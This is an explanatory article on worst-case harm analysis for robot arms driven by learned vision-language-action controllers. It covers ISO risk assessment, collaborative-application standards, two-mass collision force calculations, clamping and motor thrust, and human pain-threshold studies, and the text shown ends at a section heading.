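# Worst-case harm analysis for AI-controlled robots: estimating and limiting the damage a robot arm can do

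## What a worst-case harm analysis is and why learned control changes it

A worst-case harm analysis is the part of a safety assessment in which engineers work out how badly a machine could injure a person or damage property, and look for ways to limit that harm. For most of the history of industrial robots, engineers could start from the movements programmed into the robot. Some robots now run on a learned controller, which is software that chooses the robot's motions using a model trained on data instead of rules written by an engineer. Nobody can list such a robot's movements in advance, so the analysis needs a different starting point.

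In *Beyond Policy Patches*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a robot of this kind to clear a table. One of its two arms grasps a bowl and passes it to the other, which sets it in a draining basket. The robot then repeats this with a second bowl. Its controller is a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot motions. The final version finished the job in all 30 evaluation trials, though typical failures of the task include dropping a bowl at the handover. In a kitchen, that robot might share the table with a person drying dishes.

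ISO 12100, the international standard on the safe design of machinery, defines terms for describing what could go wrong. Its latest draft, previewed in Certifico's *ISO/DIS 12100.3* (2026), defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The moving forearm is a hazard, and so is a stoneware bowl, since it can break into sharp pieces. A hazardous situation exists once a person comes within reach of a hazard, for example by leaning over to pick up a plate. If an arm then swings the wrong way and breaks the person's finger, the swing is the hazardous event and the broken finger is the harm. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. The draft covers only harm to people, but according to one of its notes, the same method works for damage to property.

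### The steps of a risk assessment

The assessment begins with the machine's limits: what it is for, who will be near it, how much space it has and how long it should last. These also include reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use the designer did not intend but that can be predicted from ordinary human behaviour. For the kitchen robot, the intended use might be clearing bowls from a table with adults present, and a foreseeable misuse is telling it to pass the bread knife.

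Next the assessors identify hazards. The practical guide for this step is an ISO technical report from 2012, reissued in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024). It says a team can work from the top down, starting with a checklist of injuries such as crushing and cutting and asking what could cause each one, or from the bottom up, taking each hazard and asking in how many ways something could go wrong. The bottom-up search is more thorough but can take too long to be practical. ISO treats identification as the most important step because people don't reduce risks they haven't noticed. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says the record for each hazard should state who or what it could affect, what would trigger it, which signals would reveal it and how severe the result could be.

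Next, the team estimates the risk by rating the severity of the harm and then its probability, which depends on how often people are exposed, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether the person could get out of the way. It then evaluates whether the risk needs further reduction. If it does, the team changes something and repeats all the stages, because a remedy can create its own hazard. For example, a screen between the person and the robot also adds an edge that the arm can trap a hand against.

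ISO acknowledges in the guide that different teams will not always reach the same detailed results for similar situations, so this kind of analysis is not measurement in the strict sense. According to ISO, the benefit comes from following a disciplined process rather than from precise results.

### Severity, and which "worst" to use

Severity scales differ between methods. An example in the Bureau of Indian Standards guide has four levels. A catastrophic harm is death or a disability that ends a person's working life. A serious harm is a severe injury after which the person eventually returns to work. A moderate harm needs more than first aid but lets the person return to the same job, and a minor harm needs first aid at most. A risk matrix gives a risk rating to each combination of these severity levels with four levels of probability, from "very likely" to "remote".

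But which harm should the team rate? ISO's own illustration is a cut. A cut can kill if it becomes septic or severs an artery, so death is nearly always conceivable, and rating every sharp edge as lethal would make the scale useless. Rating only the most likely outcome goes wrong in the other direction. Suppose the robot drops a bowl and the person cuts a hand on a shard. A team might fill in the matrix like this:

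| Outcome of the cut | Severity | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely: a nick that needs a plaster | Minor | Likely | Low |
| Credible worst: a severed tendon, surgery, weeks off work | Serious | Unlikely | Medium |
| Worst conceivable: death from blood loss or infection | Catastrophic | Remote | Low |

The credible worst case is the most severe outcome that assessors think could realistically occur, and here it also gives the highest risk. ISO advises rating several representative severities and keeping the one that yields the highest risk, but it also notes in the guide that, in practice, estimation usually centres on the credible worst case.

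The weak point is the word "credible", because it brings a judgement of probability into what looks like a statement about severity, and the matrix is very sensitive to such judgements. If the team moves the fatal cut from "remote" to "likely", its risk jumps from low to high. ISO admits that hard data on probability are rare and that the choice is mostly subjective. Experienced people can base that choice on decades of operation for a type of press, but they have very little evidence for a model that finished training last month. This is the main reason to rely on severity instead.

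### What learned control changes

A programmed arm follows a known path. An assessor can trace that path, find the spots where a hand would fit between the arm and something solid, and make them safe. A learned controller may command any motion that the motors and the limits around them permit, so the assessor has no known path to trace.

ISO looked at this problem in a 2021 technical report on machine learning, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reissued as another part of its *Safety of Machinery* (2024). Its main example is a driverless factory vehicle. The conventional version runs on fixed routes, mostly apart from people, while the AI version picks its own route and speed and crosses areas where people turn up at random. The hazard in both cases is a collision, but the AI version may go faster, accelerate harder, turn suddenly or enter places without enough clearance. The remedies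 are sensors that slow or stop the vehicle near people, and a speed limit low enough that contact does no harm. ISO concludes that the ordinary ISO 12100 process can deal completely with the risks of AI in machinery, provided the manufacturer specifies limits of use and the risks are assessed within them.

The report's conclusion depends mostly on that condition. The report leaves out machines designed to act beyond specified limits, and it also leaves out safety systems that themselves use AI. Its conclusion therefore holds only if something other than the learned model keeps the machine within its limits.

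Experiments by Jiang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that an assessor could instead study the model and predict what it will do. In a task where the robot fits a peg into a hole, a small specialist controller took over for the difficult last phase and succeeded every time. When the researchers trained the main model on ten of those successful runs, its success rate fell to 60 percent (18 of 30 trials). The model picked up the specialist's jittery motion along with its skill, and small deviations took it into positions that its training data hardly covered. A later training method fixed these problems, but before that the robot moved badly and failed often, even though all ten of the runs it learned from had succeeded.

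The alternative is to treat the controller as arbitrary. The analyst assumes nothing about what the model wants, knows or usually does, and asks what the hardware, the objects and the surroundings allow. Write *u* for a sequence of commands and *U* for all the sequences that the motors and any independent limits let through. Write *s* for a scenario (who stands where, what lies on the table) and *S* for the scenarios the assessor has chosen to cover. If *H*(*u*, *s*) is the severity of the resulting harm, then a worst-case bound is a value *B* such that

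*H*(*u*, *s*) ≤ *B* for every *u* in *U* and every *s* in *S*.

The bound does not depend on the model, so a developer can retrain the robot every week without invalidating it, as long as the hardware, the independent limits and the scenarios stay the same. An assessment based on observed behaviour stops being valid each time the model changes.

The analyst still has to use judgement, but about scenarios rather than commands. For example, they must decide whether *S* includes a toddler whose head is level with the tabletop, or a knife in the draining basket. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to put such assumptions in writing, and says a safety claim should name the intended users, the task, the environment and the kinds of contact it permits.

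Worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic. A model trained to clear bowls will probably never swing an arm at full speed towards someone's face, and a robot designed on the assumption that it might will be slower and weaker than it needs to be. But thirty clean trials are weak evidence for that "probably never", because a robot that fails in 9 percent of attempts would still have about a 6 percent chance of passing all thirty. A better way to make the analysis less pessimistic is to shrink *U* and *S*, for example with a speed limit that the model cannot override or a rule that no knives go on the table.

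The arbitrary-controller assumption also requires the analyst to consider the objects around the arm. *Physical AI* includes a robot mixing incompatible cleaning agents among its hazards. A weak, slow arm can do this as well as a strong one, so no limit on speed or force bounds the harm, and the only way to bound it is to control which objects are within reach.

ISO 12100 is still being revised to cover AI. The draft that went to ballot in July 2026 brings AI into the standard's scope for the first time and adds a reference to AI whose behaviour evolves by itself. An earlier draft failed its vote, and CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* describes a continuing dispute over "tolerable risk", a concept the EU's Machinery Regulation does not recognise.

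### How a robot and a person collide

When the harm comes from the arm itself, much depends on whether the person can move away. In unconstrained contact, the arm hits a hand in open space and pushes it aside. In constrained contact, also called clamping, the hand is against a tabletop or wall and cannot give way. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) explain in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* that clamping is worse for the same arm at the same speed. A free hand recoils and carries off some of the arm's energy as motion, whereas a clamped hand has to absorb nearly all the transferred energy in its tissue.

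A collision begins with a brief impact peak, called the transient phase, which the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 takes to last less than half a second. Sustained pressing, called the quasi-static phase, may follow. The specification's force limits are at least twice as high for the transient phase, because tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one.

Learned control matters most in the pressing phase. An engineer can program an arm to back off as soon as it touches something. An arbitrary controller may keep pushing, so the analyst must assume it will push until the motors reach their maximum force or a separate device stops them. A two-armed robot can also trap a hand without a wall. Moving the table into the middle of the room removes some places where a hand could get caught, but the two grippers can still close on a hand that reaches for the bowl between them.

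Severity also depends on more than force. Pagliarani and colleagues list speed, the shape of the contact surface, the body region and the arm's effective mass (the part of its mass that counts in a collision) among the factors that determine how bad an impact is. Clamping, sharp tools, heat, electricity and chemicals each need their own criteria.

### Which remedies come first

ISO 12100 puts protective measures in a fixed order. Safer design comes first, which for the kitchen means plastic bowls that do not shatter. Safeguards come second, such as a laser scanner that stops the arms when someone steps up to the table. Instructions come last, such as a warning to keep children out of the room while the robot works.

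The measures are ordered by durability. Soranno, Görnemann and Schumacher (2019) observe in *Risk Assessment and Risk Reduction for Machinery* that a measure built into the machine is likely to stay effective, while safeguards can fail or people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions. All three work for SICK, a company that sells safeguards, which makes their admission that safeguards can fail more persuasive.

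In a worst-case analysis, it also matters that guards and sensors have little or no effect on severity, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards guide. They keep people away from the hazard or make the hazardous event rarer. The scanner in the kitchen doesn't change how hard the worst possible blow would be. Reducing the energy lowers severity, through lower force, lower speed or less height to fall from.

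Speed limits don't fit neatly into this scheme because some are physical and others are enforced by software. A motor that cannot turn any faster lowers the worst case permanently, while a software limit lowers it only as long as the software and its sensors work. Engineers therefore grade such software functions by performance level, a scale of reliability. A safety shield, which checks the learned controller's commands and passes only those it has verified as safe to the motors, has the same limitation. A software limit or a shield can reduce *U*, but the resulting bound is only as reliable as the device that enforces it.

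### Collaborative applications, not collaborative robots

For years, manufacturers have sold light, rounded arms as "collaborative robots", or cobots, fit to work beside people without a cage. Zanella and colleagues warn that the label may lead buyers to believe the arm is inherently safe and neglect other precautions. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, no longer treats a robot as collaborative in itself. Engineers can now design, verify and validate only an application as collaborative. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) lists "collaborative application" and "collaborative task" among the newly defined terms. The trade magazine ELE Times reports that the ISO working group advises against using the word "cobot" at all, because any robot can work in a collaborative application with the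 right external equipment.

Nelson Shea, who chaired the working group, explains in *Warning! Explicit Content* (2025) that an application includes the gripper or tool on the end of the arm, the intended use, the task program and the workpiece. An arm that is harmless with a sponge may be dangerous with a knife, so the assessment has to cover the combination. This fits the arbitrary-controller view well, except that a vision-language-action model has no fixed task program. The person at the table can change the task, and with it the workpiece, by speaking a sentence. The assessor must then either use some means outside the model to restrict which instructions and objects the robot will accept, or assess the worst combination within the robot's reach.

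The kitchen robot also falls outside this standard. The second part excludes household products, places open to the public and inherently dangerous loads, such as acids (ISO, 2025). A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the safety principles of the ISO 10218 series can be applied to other robots, so an assessor may use them to assess the kitchen robot but cannot certify it under the series.

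## Calculating how hard a robot arm can hit or crush

A worst-case bound needs a figure for the harm. For a blow from a robot arm, engineers usually get that figure from a short calculation with masses and speeds, which ISO first published in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066. The calculation is used in power and force limiting, a method that lets the robot touch a person as long as the force, pressure or energy stays below a set limit. According to Zanella and colleagues, ISO moved the method into Annex M of ISO 10218-2 in 2025 without changing the limits. The calculation now has some legal weight in Europe because the EU listed both parts of ISO 10218 as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* reports. A manufacturer who follows them can therefore presume that its machine meets the legal safety requirements they cover.

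### Two masses and a spring

The model treats a collision as motion along one line, the direction of impact. The robot's effective mass, m_R, moves at speed v towards the body part's effective mass, m_H, which is at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the tissue. Compressing the spring by a distance x takes a force kx, and no other force acts.

After first contact the spring slows the robot and pushes the body part away. The compression grows for as long as the robot is the faster of the two, so the load peaks at the moment when both move at the same speed, w. Momentum is conserved, which gives

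m_R v = (m_R + m_H) w.

The robot arrived with kinetic energy ½ m_R v². At the peak the two masses together still carry ½ (m_R + m_H) w², and the spring holds the difference. Putting in the value of w, that difference is

E = ½ μ v², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H).

The quantity μ is the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two energies equal gives the peak force, and turning the formula round gives the allowed speed:

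F = v √(μk) and v_max = F_max / √(μk).

F_max is the highest force the standard permits on that body part, a limit that rests mainly on pain tests with volunteers.

### One arm, three collisions

An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg load has an effective mass, m_R, of 12 kg under ISO's simplified rule, which adds half the moving mass to the whole load. According to Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, the standard gives the hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg and a stiffness of 75 N/mm. The chest values are 40 kg and 25 N/mm. The limit on the brief peak force of an impact is 280 N for both. At 280 N, a spring with the chest's stiffness stores 1.57 J, which agrees with the chest energy limit of 1.6 J that Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) list in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*.

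For a clamped hand, m_H is in effect infinite, and μ becomes simply m_R.

| Contact | Reduced mass μ | Speed allowed at 280 N | Peak force at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, free to move | 9.2 kg | 0.58 m/s | 961 N |
| Hand, free to move | 0.57 kg | 1.35 m/s | 414 N |
| Hand, clamped | 12 kg | 0.30 m/s | 1,897 N |

The last column is the relevant one for an arbitrary controller. If the learned model commands 2 m/s and nothing prevents it, the arm carries 24 J, of which 18.5 J goes into the chest, about twelve times the energy limit. The force is only 3.4 times the force limit, because force is proportional to speed and energy to the square of speed.

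The force also peaks quickly, so a robot that detects a collision only when it hits something hard has usually delivered the peak force already. In the model, the peak comes after a quarter of an oscillation, (π/2)√(μ/k), which is 30 milliseconds for the chest and 20 for the clamped hand. Thumm and colleagues used a force sensor and a reaction that starts within 100 milliseconds, which they say is useful for limiting the pressing that follows.

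At the 1.35 m/s allowed for contact with a free hand, the arm has 11 J of kinetic energy, and the hand's tissue absorbs only about 0.5 J. Zanella and colleagues warn that the remaining energy can cause secondary movement. In the kitchen, the arm would push the hand ahead of it at about 1.3 m/s. If the hand then hits the edge of the sink, the arm clamps it there, with a force of roughly 1,220 N by the same formula. The speed allowed for a free hand is therefore safe only where nothing solid is behind the hand.

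The speed v is also the arm's speed relative to the person. Thumm and colleagues take 1.6 m/s, from a standard on positioning safeguards, as the fastest a body part approaches a robot. But their method, like most such methods, assumes that the person doesn't actively move into a harmful contact. Without that assumption, a person moving at 1.6 m/s towards the 2 m/s arm would take about 1,730 N on the chest, and a person moving at the same speed into a stationary arm would take 770 N. No controller can prevent the collision with a stationary arm, so it is reasonable to leave it out of the bound, but the assessor should state the exclusion.

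### Which design measures lower the maximum

The table below recalculates the 2 m/s blow with one change at a time. The pad is 16 mm thick when uncompressed and has a stiffness of 3,000 N/m.

| Change | Chest | Free hand | Clamped hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 961 N | 414 N | 1,897 N |
| Effective mass halved to 6 kg | 722 N | 405 N | 1,342 N |
| Pad added | 951 N | 337 N | 1,882 N |
| Speed halved to 1 m/s | 480 N | 207 N | 949 N |

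Reducing speed is the most dependable way to reduce force, because force falls in proportion to speed whatever the arm hits. The 2 m/s figure must therefore be the fastest speed the hardware or an independent limit allows, not the speed of a typical task. On the UR10e, a common collaborative arm, the least restrictive safety preset permits a tool speed of 5 m/s and the second most restrictive permits 0.75 m/s. With an effective mass of 15 kg, the model gives about 2,610 N on the chest at the first setting and 390 N at the second, which is still above 280 N.

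Reducing the robot's mass helps less, because force varies with the square root of μ. Halving its effective mass reduces the force of a clamped blow by 29 percent and of a blow to the chest by 25 percent. It barely changes the force on a free hand, because the hand's own small mass already determines μ. The load deserves more attention than the arm, because the load's mass counts in full and the arm's counts by half. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) specifies that the load includes both the tool and the workpiece. A UR10e can lift 12.5 kg, which raises its effective mass under ISO's rule from 15 to 27.5 kg and lowers the speed allowed for a clamped hand from 0.26 to about 0.20 m/s. A robot that chooses what to pick up therefore has to be assessed with the heaviest thing it can lift.

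Padding performs well in tests and poorly against the worst case. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, measured 2,250 collisions on three arms, with and without a soft sensing cover. With the sensing switched off, the cover cut the peak force of free impacts by about 40 percent. On a clamped UR10e it cut the peak by only about 6 percent. They then added a term to the energy balance:

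½ μ v² = F²/2k + ½ k_s d²,

where k_s is the stiffness of the pad and d is how far it can compress. Their pad absorbs 0.38 J and is flat once the force reaches 48 N. That is a lot compared with the 0.5 J a hand may take, and it raises the allowed speed for the worked arm's clamped hand from 0.30 to 0.39 m/s. Against 24 J it is negligible. To bring the 2 m/s chest blow down to 280 N, even an ideal pad that pushed back with exactly 280 N the whole way would have to compress by 6 cm.

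A cover that senses contact can do more than padding alone, because it signals at first touch, before the hard arm underneath reaches the person. When the skin triggered the UR10e's emergency stop, peak forces in clamped tests fell by 56 percent on average, but those tests went no faster than 0.5 m/s. An arm moving at 2 m/s crosses 16 mm of padding in 8 milliseconds, which leaves little time for braking.

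Contact area changes the pressure but not the force. IBF Solutions explains that pressure is usually the tighter limit for sharp edges, and force for broad contact. Zanella and colleagues calculate that doubling the contact area doubles the allowed speed, but only while pressure is the tighter limit. Thumm and colleagues allow a clamped hand 0.49 J from a blunt surface and 0.02 J from an edge. Because allowed speed varies with the square root of allowed energy, turning an edge towards the person reduces it by a factor of about five, as much as making the arm 25 times heavier would.

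For the arm in this example, the first things to change are top speed, exposed edges and the places where a hand could get trapped, followed by the weight of the links. Leaving a gap so that the hand can move away reduces the force of the 2 m/s impact from 1,897 N to 414 N, a larger reduction than halving the speed gives. Padding is useful for everyday bumps, but it should count for little in the worst-case bound.

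### Assumptions that can make the answer too low

Engineers often describe ISO's formula as cautious, and in many tests it was. Svarny and colleagues found cases where an arm could move up to four times faster than the formula allows and still meet the force limit. But the formula can only serve as a bound if it also holds in unfavourable cases.

The standard derives its limit by assuming a fully inelastic collision, in which the robot and the body part do not rebound from each other. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) calls that assumption highly conservative, a common criticism that seems mistaken. Zanella and colleagues answer that any rebound happens after the moment of greatest compression, when the tissue has already taken its peak load, so it does not affect that peak. The derivation above supports them,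 since it does not involve rebound.

The linear spring is a more serious weakness, because real contacts tend to stiffen as they compress. *Modeling Human–Robot Impact Dynamics in Collaborative Applications* (Caneschi, Bottin and Rosati, 2026) describes two alternatives. In the Hertz model, force grows with compression raised to a power, typically 1.5 for rounded surfaces, and the Hunt–Crossley model adds damping. With a power of 1.5, the energy balance makes peak force grow as v to the power 1.2. If a Hertz spring and the linear spring agree at the chest's limit of 280 N and 0.58 m/s, then at 2 m/s the Hertz spring gives about 1,230 N, 28 percent more than the linear spring's 961 N. Both forces are calculated, not measured. At 961 N, the linear model predicts 38 mm of chest compression, but its spring constant was chosen for far smaller loads. The model is therefore more reliable for setting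 a speed limit near the pain threshold than for predicting what happens far above it.

ISO's treatment of clamping is worse, because the error is large and occurs at ordinary speeds. The method lowers the force limit for sustained contact but keeps the body part's normal mass in the formula, as if it could still recoil. For the arm in the worked example and a hand limit of 140 N, this allows a speed of 0.68 m/s, at which a trapped hand would take a peak force of about 640 N. Treating the hand as immobile gives the correct speed limit of 0.15 m/s. Zanella and colleagues conclude that ISO's approach may underestimate the risk when clamping is possible, and recommend setting the body part's mass, m_H, to infinity.

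The definitions in ISO/TS 15066 conflict, according to Kirschner and colleagues, so assessors can't settle this by reading them more carefully. The document first calls a contact quasi-static if the body part cannot move, but later also requires the force to last. Many modern arms back away after a collision, so a clamped contact ends almost at once and fits neither category cleanly. One assessor might treat it as a free impact with a 0.6 kg hand, and another might use an infinite mass. In the worked example, those readings give speeds of 1.35 and 0.30 m/s for the same arm, hand and table. Only the slower speed is defensible for a worst-case analysis.

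Engineers at the robot maker ABB extended the two-mass model so that the predicted clamping force depends on how sensitively the robot detects a collision, and checked it against measurements on one of the company's arms (Byner, Clever and colleagues, 2022, *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*). An assessor can use such a model for a robot with a learned controller if the collision detection works independently of that controller.

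Human effective mass is the remaining weak point in the calculation. Zanella and colleagues note that a typical forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but ISO assigns it 2 kg because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. A thigh weighs about 10 kg but counts as 75 kg because a standing person's leg cannot recoil. These adjustments are sensible, but they assume a posture. Someone who leans on a stiff, straight arm puts more than a hand's mass behind the hand. If we use the 5.6 kg that Thumm and colleagues give for a whole arm, the allowed speed for the same robot falls from 1.35 to 0.52 m/s.

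### The half-mass rule

So far the robot's effective mass has been estimated with ISO's rule of half the moving mass plus the load. The rule needs only these two masses, but they can be hard to get. Of four commercial arms that Kirschner and colleagues examined, only the UR10e had reliable published figures for the masses of its joints.

The rule's critics agree that it is inaccurate but differ on whether it overestimates or underestimates the mass. Benzi and colleagues argue that it overestimates the mass in most cases, which slows robots down needlessly. Thumm and colleagues, relying on earlier experiments by Kirschner's group, say the rule is incorrect and should be replaced by the reflected mass, which is the effective mass calculated from the arm's actual posture. Zanella and colleagues explain that the true value can be higher or lower than ISO's, so the rule is too cautious in some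 postures and unsafe in others.

A uniform 20 kg rod swinging about one end with no load shows why. The half-mass rule gives it an effective mass of 10 kg everywhere. Mechanics gives 6.7 kg for a blow with the tip, because most of the rod's mass lies closer to the pivot and moves more slowly. It gives 26.7 kg for a blow with the midpoint. The rule therefore overestimates the effective mass at the tip and badly underestimates it at the midpoint, which corresponds to the elbow or forearm of a real arm.

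For a whole arm, the reflected mass m_n in a direction n is given by

1/m_n = nᵀ J D⁻¹ Jᵀ n.

Here D is the arm's inertia matrix, which describes how its mass resists motion at each joint, and J is the Jacobian, which converts joint speeds into the speed of the contact point. Both change with the joint angles. As the arm straightens, it becomes less able to move along its own length, so in that direction the right-hand side approaches zero and m_n grows without limit.

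Zanella and colleagues calculated how much the correction changes the allowed speed of the Franka Panda, a light research arm, over a grid of positions and 20 directions of impact. For impacts to the chest, ISO's constant mass allowed on average only 57 percent of the speed that the reflected mass allowed. For a free hand, where the robot's mass hardly matters, it allowed 90 percent. Those averages support the claim that the rule is usually cautious, but they can't set a worst-case bound, which depends on the posture with the largest reflected mass that the controller could choose.

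A search through every posture would find it, but there is a shortcut. The rod's midpoint is four times as heavy as its tip and moves half as fast, so both deliver the same energy. More generally, for a person standing still, the energy an arm brings to a collision in any one direction cannot exceed its total kinetic energy T. This gives

F ≤ √(2kT)

for free and clamped contact alike, without knowing where or in what direction the arm strikes. If the rod's tip moves at 2 m/s, T is 13.3 J and the bound for a clamped hand is about 1,410 N. Limiting total energy is pessimistic for many glancing blows, but it removes the effective mass from the argument altogether, and some safety shields check energy in real time for a similar reason.

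The formula still leaves out the motors. Svarny and colleagues estimated the UR10e's effective mass from its speed before impact and the force recorded up to the peak. At low speeds in some positions, the estimate was 60 kg, while the calculated reflected mass was 12.5 kg. They suggest that the calculation must also include the arm's dynamics and controller. A motor that keeps driving during contact would make the arm seem heavier, especially at low speeds, when the moving mass contributes little to the force.

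### Is 0.25 m/s slow enough?

ISO 10218-2 also has a much simpler provision based on speed. IBF Solutions lists reduced speed, capped at 250 mm/s, among the standard's mandatory safety functions, which are functions whose failure would raise the risk. Thumm and colleagues describe a mode in which the standard treats any contact below that speed as safe. They object that this fails for heavy arms and sharp parts.

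The two-mass model supports the objection, but mainly for clamping. In a free blow to the chest at 0.25 m/s, even an infinitely heavy robot would produce only 250 N, because the 40 kg torso moves away. A clamped hand can't move away, and the peak force on it exceeds the 280 N limit once the robot's effective mass is above about 17 kg. The worked arm stays just under that limit, at 237 N. Svarny and colleagues also tested the KUKA Cybertech, a conventional industrial arm of about 255 kg. If its effective mass is 50 kg, the model gives 484 N on a clamped hand.

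The face is more delicate. For the Panda, which is far lighter, Zanella and colleagues calculate an allowed speed of 0.15 m/s if the face is free to move and 0.10 m/s if it is clamped. Thumm and colleagues use a looser limit of 0.11 J for the face, roughly four times the energy those speeds imply. That limit would still allow a Panda only about 0.20 m/s against a clamped face.

A speed cap of 0.25 m/s does not keep an arm of ordinary weight within the energy limit for sharp parts. At that speed the 12 kg arm carries 0.375 J, which is within the 0.49 J limit for a blunt surface on a clamped hand but almost nineteen times the 0.02 J limit for an edge. To stay within the edge limit, the arm would have to move at about 6 cm per second. The cap is still a useful safeguard, since slowing an arm from 2 m/s to 0.25 m/s cuts its energy by a factor of 64. But it bounds harm only if the arm is blunt,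 has a known mass and cannot reach a trapped head.

### Motors that keep pushing

All of these formulas describe a mass that coasts into the body, but the motors can go on driving the arm after contact. If they push with a constant force P against a clamped hand, they add an energy Px while the tissue compresses by x. The balance becomes ½ m_R v² + Px = ½ kx², and the peak force is

F = P + √(P² + m_R k v²).

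Suppose the arm in the worked example hits a clamped hand at 0.15 m/s. If the arm is coasting, the force peaks at 142 N, just above the sustained limit of 140 N. If the motors also push with 250 N, the force peaks at 538 N and then settles at 250 N. With a push of 120 N, it peaks at 306 N and settles at 120 N, which is within the sustained limit. These two values of the motor push, P, are the tool-force limits in the UR10e presets mentioned earlier. The formula gives a pessimistic estimate because it ignores damping and assumes full thrust from first contact, but an arbitrary controller could command full thrust.

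Tests show the same pattern. Svarny and colleagues drove a KUKA LBR iiwa, which weighs only 22 kg, against a fixed measuring device with its torque monitor and skin not set to stop it. The force exceeded the device's 500 N limit even at low speeds, so the true peak is unknown. They didn't try clamped collisions with the Cybertech unless its skin could trigger a stop, because they expected damage to the equipment.

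A speed or kinetic-energy limit cannot prevent an arm from crushing a hand against a table, because the arm is hardly moving and has almost no kinetic energy. The force comes from the controller, as Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026) explain in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. Many controllers behave like a spring between the arm's actual position and its target, and this virtual spring stays stretched if a hand blocks the way. With a stiffness of 2,000 N/m and a target 20 cm beyond the hand, the arm pushes with 400 N indefinitely. A vision-language-action model that misestimates the height of a table could set such a target without commanding any fast movement. Saqib and colleagues therefore limit the total of the kinetic energy and the energy stored in the virtual spring, by softening the controller as that total nears its limit.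 They tested this on TALOS, a humanoid robot, in simulation and on hardware.

Power matters too, because it determines how fast the motors can replace energy lost in a collision. The UR10e's stricter preset allows 200 W, enough for the motors to supply the chest's entire 1.57 J in 8 milliseconds. Zanella and colleagues cite research showing that an arm that stays within its energy limit can still make sudden, dangerous movements if nobody limits its power.

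The most direct remedy is to cap each joint's torque outside the learned controller, but the same torque produces different forces at different points along the arm. A shoulder joint producing 200 N·m pushes with 200 N one metre away and with 500 N at 40 cm, so the forearm can crush harder than the gripper. When the arm is almost straight, its joints act like a closing toggle clamp, and a modest torque can produce a very large force along the arm. Kirschner and colleagues report that the guidance in ISO/TS 15066 is to avoid contact in such postures. With a learned controller, that guidance works only if mechanical stops or independent joint limits keep the arm out of those postures.

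Stopping the motors may not free the person. In tests by Svarny and colleagues, the UR10e generally bounced back after a clamped impact, while the two KUKA arms stayed in place. The UR10e's emergency stop more than halved the peak force, but it also locked the joints and left some clamping force on the device, though less than 140 N. Saqib and colleagues point out that a person pinned against a wall may be unable to escape once the robot has stopped, so they want the arm to stay soft enough for the person to push it away.

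## Impact tests on people, tissue and dummies

The earlier calculations took the tolerable force as given, for example 280 N for a brief blow to the hand or chest. Zanella and colleagues trace the limits in ISO/TS 15066 to two sources. One is a study at the University of Mainz, which measured how hard a machine can press on a person before it hurts. The other is older recommendations from the German accident insurers, who used published research and some laboratory tests to set forces they thought carried a low risk of minor injury. Newer experiments confirm some of these limits, but their results differ widely from others.

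### Pressing until it hurts

The Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They held the body part still with vacuum cushions and pushed a rounded plunger, 14 mm square, against one of 29 marked points. The force rose by 2 to 5 N per second until the volunteer pressed a button to signal the onset of pain. DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, paid for the study.

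DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body* found that pain thresholds varied widely between people. At the pad of the index finger on the weaker hand, the median volunteer felt pain at 58 N, but a tenth felt it by 35 N and another tenth only above 102 N. The chewing muscle was much more sensitive, with a median of 15 N. Men and metal workers tolerated more than the others, while age made little difference within the range tested. The researchers found 16 small bruises in 12,047 measurements. DGUV concludes that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping a healthy person, but that the results do not transfer readily to people who are ill.

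ISO then set each limit at the third quartile of the volunteers' thresholds, as Behrens and Pliske (2019) explain in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. Three quarters of the volunteers had thresholds below that value, so a robot pressing at exactly the limit would cause pain to about three people in four. The insurers accept this because they class such contacts as what DGUV calls unpleasant strain, not as injury.

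Some of the Mainz pressure values are also in doubt. Behrens, an engineer at Fraunhofer IFF in Magdeburg, and Pliske, a physician at the university's trauma clinic, repeated the procedure on 11 people with the same type of machine. Their forces roughly matched the Mainz forces, but their pressures were far lower at most points with soft tissue. Their limit for the abdomen is 40 N/cm², compared with 140 N/cm² from Mainz, and their limit for the palm of the dominant hand is 70 N/cm², compared with 260 N/cm².

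The group had only eleven people, but a South Korean study gave similar results. The Mainz limit for the abdomen is also doubtful. In the Magdeburg tests, a blow there hurt at about 50 N/cm². If the Mainz limit were right, the abdomen would tolerate nearly three times as much pressure from slow squeezing as from a blow, but the force measurements showed the opposite at every point tested. Behrens and Pliske recommend replacing the Mainz pressure limits, and an assessor who needs a pressure limit for soft tissue already has good reason to use the lower figures.

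### Does a brief blow really allow twice the force?

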